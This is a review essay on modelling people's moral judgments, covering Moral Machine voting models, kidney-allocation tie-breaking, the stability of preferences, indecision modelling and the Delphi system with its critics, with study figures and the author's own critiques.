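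Wali and Tayyab (2026), in *Before You Poll with LLMs*, compare language models' predictions with a real deliberative poll. Their persona agents answered the second survey without access to their own answers to the first, and the researchers leave giving agents those answers to future work. So this study, too, does not test whether a model can predict someone's revised answer from their first one.

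The closest test on a normative question comes from *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models* (Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan, 2025), which used an earlier experiment on when people think someone has broken a rule. For example, if a flat bans shoes to keep the floor clean, a visitor in brand-new shoes violates the rule's text but not its purpose, and a barefoot visitor with filthy feet does the reverse. People who had to wait 15 seconds before answering gave more weight to the text and less to the purpose than people who had to answer within four seconds.

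Nunes and colleagues told language models about the same time limits, without changing how much computation the models did. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 showed no detectable change. Like people, Gemini Pro 1.5 was more likely to judge that text-only violations broke the rule under the delay (70 per cent of the time) than under the short limit (54 per cent), and so was Claude 3. Neither model reproduced the human shift on purpose-only violations, where Claude 3's answers moved in the opposite direction. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a newer and smaller model, matched the direction of people's shifts on both kinds of violation. Across the newer models, the wording of the prompt changed the effects of the time instructions much more than it changed the effects of text and purpose.

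The researchers regard it as a sign of competence when the model ignores the time limit, because the limit doesn't restrict the model. But a surrogate that ignored the limit would fail, because it should give the answer a person would give in the time available, whether hurried or considered.

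## Models fitted to votes on driverless-car dilemmas

The Moral Machine, a website created at the MIT Media Lab, collected tens of millions of answers to moral dilemmas. This was far more data than Evans and colleagues had, enough to fit much more detailed models. But the site recorded only people's immediate choices, so models fitted to its data predict immediate judgments.

### The website and its visitors

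The site shows a driverless car whose brakes have failed. The car can stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicks on the outcome they prefer. This is a variant of the trolley problem, in which a bystander can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it towards one. Each session has 13 dilemmas. The site uses 20 types of character, including pregnant women, doctors, criminals and cats. They may be passengers or pedestrians, and the pedestrians may be crossing legally or illegally.

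In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by more than two million people in 233 countries and territories. For each of nine factors, they calculated the difference between the probability of sparing characters with one attribute and the probability of sparing characters with the opposite one, averaged over the dilemmas' other features. For age, the difference was 0.49 in favour of the young. If every dilemma of this kind sets the young against the old, people spared the young about 74.5 per cent of the time and the old about 25.5 per cent.

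The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. According to *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, the weaker preferences were, in descending order, for sparing people who obey the law, people of high status, people of a healthy weight, females and pedestrians, and for keeping the car on course. Visitors' age, gender, income, education, politics and religion affected the strength of these preferences but did not reverse any.

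Visitors chose to take part, so they are not a random sample of any population. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries, which had between 101 and 448,125 respondents each. The standard error of the age figure is only 0.0008, but that measures uncertainty due to chance, not the difference between people who visit such a website and people who don't.

In 2017 a German ethics commission ruled out distinguishing between potential victims by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues warned that policymakers who follow this rule will have to explain it, and will face a backlash when a car sacrifices children. They did not argue that cars should simply do what the visitors preferred.

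### A predicted election

*A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to turn the votes into a procedure that a car could follow. The car predicts how the website's visitors would vote on a new dilemma and chooses the winning option. The dataset contained 18,254,285 choices from 1,303,778 voters.

They described each outcome with 23 numbers, which cover how many of each type of character are involved, the total number of characters, whether they are passengers, and whether they are crossing legally. They then fitted a random-utility model to each voter. This kind of model assumes that a person gives each outcome a value, called its utility, which varies somewhat at random, and chooses the outcome with the higher utility. The utility of outcome *x* is

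U(*x*) = β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β₂₃*x*₂₃ + ε

where *x*₁ to *x*₂₃ describe the outcome, the βs are the voter's weights, and ε is random variation from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance ½. If V(*x*) is the utility without the random part, the chance that the voter prefers *x* to *z* is Φ(V(*x*) − V(*z*)), where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. Equal utilities give a 50 per cent chance, and a lead of 1 gives 84 per cent. The researchers chose the weights that made each voter's recorded choices most probable.

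A car in an emergency doesn't have time to run 1.3 million models, so the researchers averaged the voters' weights on each feature in advance to make a single summary model. The car then only has to calculate each option's utility under this model and choose the option with the highest. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most common voting rules, applied to the summary model, would make that option the winner or a joint winner, so the designers don't have to decide which voting rule is best.

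Suppose a car can save either two adults or one child, and there are three voters, with invented weights:

| Model | Weight per adult | Weight per child | Utility: two adults | Utility: one child | Chance of saving the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 84% |
| Voter B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 84% |
| Voter C | 0.6 | 4.4 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 0.1% |
| Summary | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 34% |

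In an election among the three voter models, the adults win with an average of 56 per cent. But the summary model's result is to save the child, because averaging the weights reflects how strongly each voter feels, and voter C places a very large weight on children.

The paper's main accuracy figure is how often the summary model picks the same winner as an election among the voter models. It did so in 98.2 per cent of 3,000 test dilemmas with two options, and 95.1 per cent of the time with ten options. This is a good result for the summary model, but it compares models with other models, so it doesn't measure how often the system predicts what real people would choose. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how the 1.3 million voters would have voted on the test dilemmas.

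The individual voter models may be unreliable because each voter made only about 14 choices on average, and many different sets of 23 weights will usually fit 14 choices perfectly. The researchers ran simulations with 20 artificial voters whose true weights they knew. With 10 features and 30 choices per voter, the fitted weights led to the right winner among five options 84.3 per cent of the time. With 20 features, that fell to 74.6 per cent. The real data had more features than either simulation and fewer choices per voter.

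Noothigattu and colleagues expected much of the noise in individual models to cancel out across so many voters. Independent errors would mostly cancel out, but any error that most voters share would remain in the average.

### Borrowing from other voters

In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) learned more from each person's few answers by replacing the separate character types with features that several types share, such as being female, old or a doctor. This leaves 18 weights to estimate for each person. They tested the method on real choices.

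Their model is also hierarchical, which means that it estimates each person's weights together with the group's average and spread, using everyone's answers. It assumes that people's weights follow a bell curve around the group average. If a person never had to choose whether to save a doctor, the model relies mostly on the group's weight for doctors. It also learns which weights go together. If people who give infants a high weight tend to do the same for pregnant women, the model can use one choice about an infant to help estimate both weights.

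The test measured how accurately the model predicts individuals' answers, which the 98.2 per cent figure does not. Kim and colleagues sampled between 4 and 128 respondents, fitted the model to the first eight answers from each, and predicted the remaining five. They compared it with three simpler models. Two used the same weights for everyone, one with character types and the other with shared features. The third fitted each person separately. Adding respondents did not improve the separate models, because each used only one person's answers. The hierarchical model kept improving and did better than all three. It outperformed the same-weights models because it used information about the individual, and the separate models because it also used information about the group.

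Kim and colleagues also compared the model's predictions with how long people took to decide, using 22,451 judgments by 1,727 Americans. People tended to take longer when the model's predicted chance of swerving was near 50 per cent. A slow answer in these data may therefore mean that the person had little preference either way, so it would be risky to assume that slower answers were more carefully considered.

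Researchers still use models of this kind. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses Moral Machine weights, as Kim and colleagues did, but treats each of 137 countries as a single voter.

### What a weighted sum misses

All the models above assume that the value of an outcome is a weighted sum of its features. In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) used 15,226,477 choices between two groups of pedestrians to find what this assumption misses. Their starting model added up a weight for each character, with one penalty if the car had to swerve and another if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. They also trained a neural network, which can learn how features interact without being told which interactions to look for.

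To improve a simple model, Agrawal and colleagues looked for the dilemmas where its predictions differed most from those of a neural network trained on millions of choices. Researchers usually look for the cases where a model's predictions are furthest from the data, but Agrawal and colleagues argued that this works badly in very large datasets. If *f* is the true pattern, *g* is the simple model's prediction, and σ² is the variance of the noise in the data, the average squared gap between model and data is the average of (*f* − *g*)² plus σ². With enough cases, the largest gaps will mostly be noise. The network can smooth out much of that noise because it also learns from similar dilemmas.

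The largest gap between the simple model and the data shows why this helps. The car was heading for four people, with a dog and three cats on the other side, and 99.4 per cent of 649 participants apparently chose to kill the people. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11.3 to 25.5 per cent did. The network predicted 16.8 per cent and the simple model 11.5, so neither needed correcting. (Chance could hardly produce a result like this with 649 people. A fault in the data or a prank seems more likely.)

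The comparison with the network revealed a mistake in the simple model. *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), an earlier version of the work, gives the example of a car heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, with a cat crossing legally on the other side. People saved the woman 77.9 per cent of the time. The network predicted 79.7 per cent, but the simple model predicted only 41.1 per cent, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between a woman and a cat. People seemed to apply a rule that humans come before animals, whatever the other circumstances. The researchers added that rule and five similar ones, including one for young against old, and then repeated the process.

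| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Both (the starting model) | 75.6% |
| With six added rules | 76.0% |
| After three more rounds | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Estimated upper bound | 80.4% |

The final model was as accurate as the network, and its weights could still be interpreted. It was only 1.2 percentage points more accurate than the starting model, a gain that matters little for prediction but more for understanding how people judge these cases. The researchers ran new experiments with about 2,000 paid participants to check three of the patterns they had found.

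Criminals were an exception to the rule about humans and animals. When the alternative was killing a dog, participants saved criminals at a rate 11 to 28 per cent lower than they saved other people. Another exception arose in choices between an old person and a child who was crossing illegally. Adding the same adult to both sides tended to make people less willing to save the child's side, perhaps because an adult should have known better. In a weighted sum, the added adults would cancel out. Three of the four comparisons where the researchers expected this effect were statistically significant.

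The upper bound in the table is the accuracy of predicting the most common answer to each dilemma, measured on the same data used to find those answers, which inflates it. If only one person answered a dilemma, for example, the prediction is automatically right. The real limit for a model without information about the individual is therefore probably below 80.4 per cent, though a model with such information might exceed that figure. The bound also isn't a noise ceiling, because it doesn't use repeated answers from the same people.

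### Language models and the nine averages

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) tests language models that were not fitted to the votes. Takemoto presented up to 10,000 generated dilemmas to 75 model configurations, which included different versions and settings of the same models. From each configuration's choices, he calculated the nine average effects that Awad and colleagues had calculated for people. He scored each configuration by the Euclidean distance between its nine effects and the human ones, so a score of zero is a perfect match.

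The distance fell roughly in proportion to *S* to the power of −0.10, where *S* is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A model ten times larger is therefore about 21 per cent closer to the human averages, and halving the distance takes a model about a thousand times larger. The configurations ranged from 0.27 billion to 1,000 billion parameters, though the figures for proprietary models were estimates. Size accounted for half the variation in distance on a logarithmic scale (R-squared = 0.50).

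Models that reason at length before answering were also closer to the human averages, particularly among the smaller models. Those averages came from quick choices by the website's visitors, so the result does not show that longer reasoning brought the models closer to people's considered views. Takemoto found no detectable effect of release date after allowing for size, but 95 per cent of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which left little time for a trend to appear.

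The distance is a measure of aggregate accuracy, and it can rank models in an odd order. Take a simplified case in which people save the young over the old 74.5 per cent of the time, and a model follows one of three rules:

| Rule | Average effect of age | Distance from people's 0.49 | Individual choices matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0.49 | 50% |
| Always save the young | 1 | 0.51 | 74.5% |
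| Save the young at random, 74.5% of the time | 0.49 | 0 | 62% |

A model that always sides with the majority matches the most individual choices but has the worst distance of the three, slightly worse than a coin toss. So a falling distance could mean that larger models weigh the factors better, or partly that their answers are less extreme.

Average effects also leave out the interactions that Agrawal and colleagues found, so a model could match the overall preference for humans over animals and still miss the exception for criminals. The human averages combine countries with different preferences. Takemoto notes that participants came mostly from Western countries, and that the results might differ in a comparison with another region.

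### Quick votes on artificial cases

One objection to basing decisions on these votes is that they are quick reactions to situations almost nobody will face. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* calls the starkest form of the dilemma "thankfully rare". Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may be poorly informed or may answer without much thought, and that the dilemmas leave out probabilities and degrees of injury.

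The range of options may also affect which preferences people express. *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* describes a survey in which people wanted a car to stay in its lane and make an emergency stop by default, whether or not this led to the best outcome. Visitors to the Moral Machine couldn't tell the car to brake, and keeping it on course was the weakest of their nine preferences.

According to Inside Science, the researchers replied that ordinary driving involves the same trade-offs on a larger scale. Over millions of journeys, the way cars drive will lead to more deaths among cyclists or more among passengers, even if no single journey involves a choice between them. They call this the statistical trolley problem. It is a good reason to care about the trade-offs, but the website's dilemmas involved deaths that were certain, and people might answer differently about small changes in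 risk.

Noothigattu and colleagues defend the vote itself on different grounds. They argue that combining people's opinions is a reasonable way to decide what a car should do in an emergency, because centuries of philosophical debate have produced no agreed ethical principles to program into it, and the car will do something regardless. They would use the vote only after every technical way of avoiding the dilemma had failed and if the law had not settled the matter.

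*Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that Noothigattu and colleagues call the system's decisions "credible" without showing that a credible decision is an ethical one. People may also prefer an outcome for reasons unrelated to ethics. *Goodness behind a wheel* reports that some scholars favour a compromise that combines the public's intuitions with expert judgment. Designers might instead try to correct the votes for ignorance and bias, but they would need a way to tell which votes were mistaken.

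I think the procedural defence survives the first objection, because an election can be a legitimate way to decide without being a reliable guide to what is right.

But its legitimacy depends on who votes and on whether the votes are really theirs. The voters here are visitors to a website, and their votes come from models. Noothigattu and colleagues did not measure how accurately those models predict real choices.

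Both problems are smaller in a later application that some of the same researchers built with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that decides which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and employees, who knew the problem and would be affected by the results. Many answered up to 100 comparisons each, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted their choices with about 90 per cent accuracy.

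## Models of who should receive a kidney

Donated kidneys are scarce, and several countries use algorithms to help decide who gets one. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are medically incompatible with them swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other patients have type B and donors of type A. The first patient can swap with either of the other two, but not with both. Either swap results in two transplants, so an algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants would choose between them arbitrarily.

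In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) proposed using people's moral judgments to break ties in kidney exchange.

### From choices to a tie-breaking rule

They first asked 100 people online which patient attributes an allocation policy morally ought to consider and which it ought to ignore. People most often said it should consider age (80 mentions), though the instructions had given age as an example. Behaviour that affects health came next with 53 mentions, then general health with 44. Having dependents got only 18, and the researchers left it out.

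Each of the three chosen attributes had two values. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. These values make eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. A new group of 289 people chose who should get the kidney in every pair.

Freedman and colleagues then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for turning pairwise choices into scores. If profile *i* has score *pᵢ* and profile *j* has score *pⱼ*, the chance that a random respondent prefers *i* is *pᵢ* / (*pᵢ* + *pⱼ*). The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank scored 1, and the same person with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that 1 / 1.236, or 81 per cent, of respondents would choose the first. The 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission scored 0.003.

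These scores measure how often people choose a profile, not how much more they value saving that patient. Survey participants also never compared saving one patient with saving two. The researchers therefore never let the scores reduce the number of transplants. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of patients it can match, then chooses the solution with the highest total score among those that match that many patients.

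In 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, the ordinary algorithm matched about 62 per cent of patients whatever their profile. The new one matched about the same share overall, but matched patients with the top profile nearly twice as often as those with the bottom one. Almost all the change was among pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs had plenty of possible partners, so they rarely missed a transplant because of a tie.

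Replacing the scores with evenly spaced numbers in the same order made very little difference. For this purpose, the model only has to rank the profiles correctly, which is much easier than predicting each respondent's answer. Freedman and colleagues presented the work as a proof of concept and did not recommend using their weights in a real exchange.

### Asking the same person again

Respondents in that survey judged each pair once. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to make similar choices in ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons. Six of these were repeated in every session, with the patients and their features reordered to make the cases harder to recognise. The larger of the two studies analysed answers from 52 people and showed the repeated cases twice per session. Participants answered quickly, with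 a median time of six seconds.

A person's stability on a case is the share of occasions on which they gave their more common answer. It averaged at least 99 per cent on three cases where nearly everyone agreed, and 86 to 88 per cent on three that divided the participants. Only five of the 52 participants never changed their answer to any of the six cases.

On the three divisive cases, two answers from the same person conflict 17 to 20 per cent of the time, more often than those averages suggest.

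Boerstler and colleagues found no sign that haste caused the instability. On the divisive cases, people took longer over answers that differed from their usual one, for example 13.7 seconds on average instead of 9.1. The number of features on which the patients differed didn't explain much either. Answers were less stable when a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the participant's choices gave the two patients similar scores. This is awkward for anyone fitting such a model, because close calls also reveal the most about how a person trades one feature against another.

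The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. In the larger study, models from two of the same person's sessions agreed on 79.6 per cent of pairs. Some disagreement is inevitable with only 60 choices to learn from. To estimate how much, the researchers simulated a respondent who always gives the kidney to whoever has waited longest, breaks ties in favour of whoever has more elderly dependents, and so on. Models fitted to this respondent's sessions agreed 88.6 per cent of the time.

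Boerstler and colleagues took the gap as evidence that people change how they decide from one session to the next. But the simulated respondent always follows a fixed rule, so a real person with stable values who was inconsistent on close calls would also fall below 88.6 per cent. A better baseline would add random errors to the fixed rule at the rate seen in the repeated cases.

The researchers were surprised that models of different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time, almost as often as models of the same person. This comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with each other, because the models of different people learned from all of each person's sessions, and models with more data are less erratic.

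### The cost in accuracy

If a person gives their usual answer to a case 86 per cent of the time, the noise ceiling for that case is 86 per cent. Inconsistent answers also add errors to the choices a model learns from.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured the effect in a larger sample. Of 1,410 participants, 404 passed every attention check and completed at least three of five sessions. They chose between patients described by eight features, and saw six cases twice in every session. Average instability ranged from 6 to 20 per cent across cases, and was lowest where almost every feature favoured the same patient.

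Even 20 per cent is a lot on this measure. Someone who tossed a coin for all six showings of a case in three sessions would appear 66 per cent stable on average, because one side usually comes up more often by chance. A score of 80 per cent is therefore closer to coin-tossing than to perfect consistency.

Keswani and colleagues divided the participants by how stable their answers were and by how closely the models fitted to their different sessions agreed with one another. They trained a neural network on 80 per cent of each person's choices and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people who were unstable on both measures than for the 147 who were stable on both. A version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, trained on everyone's choices together made more errors for every group, and the gap between the stable and unstable groups was 5 points.

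Some of that 16-point gap follows from how the researchers formed the groups. If a person's choices are noisy, models fitted to different sessions will disagree, which puts the person in the unstable group. The same noise makes their remaining choices hard to predict. The gap is still useful because it shows that a model can work much better for some people than for others, which an average error rate would not show.

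### People who would rather flip a coin

Some inconsistent answers may come from people who would prefer not to choose. In a pilot for *Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020), 60 people had to pick one of two patients in each of 15 questions, while 62 others could also choose to flip a coin. The second group chose the coin flip in 275 of its 930 answers.

A common assumption is that people who flip a coin consider the options equal. If so, ignoring the coin flips, or splitting each into half a vote for each patient, should reproduce the result of forcing everyone to choose. Neither does:

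| How people answered | Share for the more popular patient |
|---|---|
| Had to choose a patient | 83% |
| Could flip a coin, flips ignored | 89% |
| Could flip a coin, flips split equally | 77% |

To match the first row, the people who flipped a coin would have had to choose the more popular patient about 71 per cent of the time when forced to choose. They seem to have had a preference they did not want to act on. McElfresh and colleagues give the example of two patients who differ only in that one has three drinks a week and the other four. People who have to choose overwhelmingly favour the one who drinks less, but most would flip a coin if they could. A model trained on forced choices would predict a strong preference here, without reflecting that most people think the difference shouldn't decide who gets the kidney.

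The researchers wrote down five possible reasons for indecision as mathematical models:

- the two patients seem too similar
- they seem too different (included mainly for completeness)
- neither seems deserving enough
- both seem highly deserving
- neither is better than the other on every feature.

In the first model, each patient's score is the amount by which their utility exceeds the other patient's, and flipping a coin has a fixed score, λ. The model adds random variation to all three scores and selects the option with the highest result, so a coin flip is most likely when neither patient's utility exceeds the other's by much more than λ. The other models change how the scores depend on the two utilities.

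McElfresh and colleagues tested these models on 106 new participants who had used the coin at least once. They fitted each model to 20 of a person's choices and used it to predict another 20. The "too similar" model fitted best for 27 per cent of people and the "both deserving" model for 21 per cent. A neural network fitted best for 28 per cent, but for the median person its predictions were slightly worse than random guessing, because it had overfitted the 20 training choices.

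The improvement in prediction was small. The "too similar" model typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of about 43 per cent, against 41 per cent for a standard choice model and 33 per cent for guessing among the three options. With differences this small and so few choices per person, the best-fitting model is weak evidence of anyone's real reason. It would be more direct to ask people, and they could be given the options used in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which tests language models on similar choices. Some of its prompts replace the coin-flip option with statements such as "Both patients deserve the kidney".

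### What people say about their reasoning

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 Americans about how they would allocate kidneys. Boerstler's participants had often changed their answers on two of the three comparisons discussed in the interviews.

Half of the interviewees used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature in a way that a simple weight cannot represent. For some, it mattered whether a patient had any children to care for, but not whether there were one or two. In a weighted sum, the second child adds as much as the first. Others ranked the features. One looked at years of life gained and considered dependents only if the years were close, so no number of dependents could make up for a large difference in years. Features also interacted, as when people said dependents mattered only if they were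 young.

When shown five descriptions of how people decide, many interviewees said the closest to their own approach was giving each feature a weight and adding up the weights. None of them could give exact weights, but they could say which features counted more.

It is unclear how much these mismatches reduce predictive accuracy. The interviews did not test a model's accuracy, and people may not choose the way they say they do. In the driverless-car data, adding rules for interactions improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points. The mismatches could matter more in unusual cases, where a weighted sum and a threshold are more likely to give different answers. Accuracy aside, Keswani and colleagues want models to follow people's reasoning because people may not trust a system that reaches their answer in a way they would reject.

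During the interviews, four of the 20 people interviewed changed their minds about whether a feature was relevant. One had said that the hours a patient could work after the transplant shouldn't count, but ended up using them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A survey that recorded only the final choice would have missed the change and the reason for it.

### Letting people correct the model

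Another way to learn people's reasons is to show them what a model has inferred and let them correct it. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, did this with 450 people and a set of everyday moral dilemmas. A language model wrote reasons for and against the possible actions, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy, social harmony and respect for tradition. The researchers used each participant's 20 choices to estimate how much weight that person gave each dimension.

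One group of 153 people only made choices. After each choice, the other two groups also saw three statements about what that choice implied they valued. The 146 people in one of these groups could keep or delete each statement, and the 151 in the other could change its strength on a five-step scale. The model then used this feedback as a starting estimate of each person's weights and adjusted that estimate to fit their choices.

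To measure the effect of feedback, the researchers predicted each choice from the person's other choices, with and without that person's feedback. Letting people keep or delete statements raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points, and letting them adjust the statements' strength raised it by 2.3. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, but there is no sign that more detailed editing worked better. In the group that gave no feedback, using the ten dimensions raised accuracy by 8.1 points over using ten arbitrary ones, so choosing good dimensions seems to matter at least as much as the corrections. Feedback helped most when the model had few choices to learn from.

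Giving the feedback between choices may have influenced participants' later choices. Someone who has just confirmed that they value privacy may try to be consistent in the next dilemma. The model would then predict better partly because the procedure had made people more predictable.

A parallel experiment on choosing films shows that people's approval of a model doesn't establish that it is accurate. Keeping or deleting statements did not improve accuracy (the estimate was a fall of 0.7 points), but people still clearly preferred the summary of their tastes that used their feedback.

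### Noise or a change of mind

If a person chooses patient A one week and patient B the next, a surrogate model could treat the change as noise and average the two answers, or treat it as a new opinion and use only the second. If the person changed their mind after careful thought, the average would still include a view they no longer hold, but using only the latest answer would reproduce any mistake they made through inattention.

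The order of a person's answers gives some evidence of whether they changed their mind or found the options nearly equal. Suppose someone chooses A five times and B five times over ten sessions. If all the As come first, they probably changed their mind, while an irregular mixture suggests the options seemed nearly equal to them. Their stability score is 50 per cent in both cases, because it ignores order. Only two of the 252 possible orders of five As and five Bs have a single switch, so noise would rarely produce one.

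Repeating a case within a session helps too. Suppose, using invented figures, that two answers to the same case differ 12 per cent of the time when given minutes apart and 19 per cent of the time when given days apart. The extra 7 points reflect something that changed between sessions, which could be a passing mood or a new opinion. A new opinion should last for several sessions and affect related cases. For example, someone who has decided that dependents matter less should also start choosing differently in other cases that involve dependents.

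In the 404-person study, Keswani and colleagues found that, for the most unstable participants, a model trained on one session generally made more errors the further ahead it had to predict. Steady noise would have made it equally inaccurate for every later session, so these participants' responses did change over time. Their values may have changed, or they may have become more careless. Training a model on the last session and predicting the earlier ones would help to tell which. The first session should be the hardest to predict if their values drifted, and the easiest if they became more careless.

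Even a lasting change in how people choose may not come from careful thought. Participants with stable answers tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants could have been getting tired, in which case a model should probably ignore the change, or working out what they cared about, in which case their later choices are the better guide. They conclude that researchers cannot tell which from choices alone and need to collect participants' reasons as well.

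One way to do so would be to show people their conflicting answers, ask which they stand by and why, and then check whether the explanation predicts their choices in new cases. This check is needed because people can invent a reason afterwards, and the film experiment shows that they can approve of a description that does not improve predictions. Researchers could also randomly assign some participants to receive new information or arguments between sessions and others only to answer again. Any additional change in the first group would be an effect of what they had read, but researchers would still have to judge whether the change was an improvement.

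## Language models that predict moral verdicts

The kidney models only work for patients whose differences fit a fixed list of features. A language model accepts a description of any situation in ordinary words, so it might predict verdicts on cases its makers never thought of. Researchers have tried both training a model on a very large collection of people's moral judgments and asking a general-purpose model that has had no such training.

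### Delphi and its textbook

The best-known model trained on moral judgments is Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021. Visitors typed in a situation and got back a short verdict. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) reports more than four million queries from the public.

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, which contains about 1.7 million judgments by crowdworkers, who are paid small amounts for short online tasks. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe these workers as mainly educated, white and American in the journal paper, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*. About 1.5 million of the judgments come from Social Chemistry, an earlier dataset on everyday situations. The rest come from Moral Stories (144,000 judgments on short narratives), Social Bias Frames (28,000 on prejudice)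 and ETHICS (21,000 on cases chosen for being clear-cut). Most of the situations are a phrase or a sentence long, and the labels are snapshot judgments.

The team started with UNICORN, a version of Google's 11-billion-parameter language model T5-11B that had been further trained on common-sense questions. They chose it because moral verdicts often depend on how the world works. For example, judging whether someone may ask a child to touch an electric socket with a coin requires knowing that the child could get a shock. Finally, they trained the model on the Norm Bank, rewritten as questions and answers.

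Delphi answers either with yes or no plus a short restatement, or with a free-form phrase such as "it's rude". It also classifies the act as positive, neutral or negative. It labeled killing a bear as wrong, killing one to save a child as okay, and killing one to please a child as wrong.

### What the 92.8 per cent measures

Delphi's verdicts matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8 per cent of the Norm Bank items held out of its training. OpenAI's GPT-3 matched 60.2 per cent and GPT-4 79.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training does not fully equip a language model to predict moral judgments, and that models need explicit moral teaching.

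The Delphi paper's own figures suggest that training on moral judgments raised Delphi's score less than the comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 implies. Those two models got their scores without seeing any examples of the task, and GPT-3 rose to 82.8 per cent once its prompt included some. Delphi reached 86.9 per cent after training on a thousandth of the data, which is at most 1,700 judgments, and the rest of the data added only about six points, bringing it to 93.2 per cent. Much of the gap between Delphi and GPT-4 may therefore come from Delphi's training on this dataset's format and labels.

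Test items from the same collection as the training data can't show how a model handles unfamiliar cases, so Jiang and colleagues wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple acts. Delphi was 16.1 percentage points more accurate than GPT-3 on these. When the added context made people's verdict harsher or milder, Delphi's verdict always moved in the same direction, and it matched the size of the change 74.5 per cent of the time.

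Delphi did much worse on cases from another team. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) collected 148 situations in which someone might be justified in breaking a rule. Some concerned jumping a queue. Of the people asked, 88 per cent would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar go first, but only 5 per cent would let a traveller whose flight leaves in three hours do so. Other situations concerned a stranger who pays a man to damage his neighbour's property, and others concerned a rule, invented for the study, against jumping into a summer-camp pool with a splash.

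Delphi predicted the majority's answer in 61.3 per cent of these cases, while always answering "no, keep to the rule" would have scored 60.8 per cent. On weighted F1, a measure that penalises a model for neglecting one of the two answers, Delphi scored 48.5 and random guessing 49.4. In 97.7 per cent of Delphi's errors, most people allowed an exception and Delphi did not.

A difference between the two sets of new cases probably explains the gap. In the 259 situations, the added words often have moral meaning on their own, as in driving a friend to the airport "with a car you stole". Jin and colleagues instead varied who would gain, who would lose and whether breaking the rule would defeat its purpose, so a model had to work out what the rule was for. They got the best result at the time, an F1 of 64.5, by having a GPT-3 model answer questions about the rule's purpose and the people affected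 before giving its verdict.

### A forecast or a piece of advice

Soon after Delphi launched, people were sharing verdicts from it that no sensible adviser would give. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* gives examples about buying Christmas presents for one's own children. Delphi called spending 15 dollars reasonable, 15 million okay and 15 billion wasteful. Visitors could also easily get racist and sexist verdicts. Within days the website added a disclaimer, and later terms and conditions with three boxes to tick.

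Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that better outputs would not solve the problem, and call any such model "unsafe at any accuracy". Their main objection is that a system that answers "it's wrong" is prescribing, whatever its makers intended, because a moral judgment is a claim about how things ought to be, while a survey describes what people think. They also cite the way Delphi's makers described their project, including its "moral textbook" for machines. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), an earlier version of the criticism, also notes that "Judge" is the last of the four stages Delphi's makers set out for a machine ethics system.

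Talat and colleagues also doubt that the Norm Bank describes moral opinion very well. Delphi called it bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy, which is health advice. Its verdict against Mormons drinking coffee presumably reflects a religious rule. Much of the Norm Bank's source material came from Reddit, particularly "Am I the Asshole?", a forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask strangers who was in the wrong.

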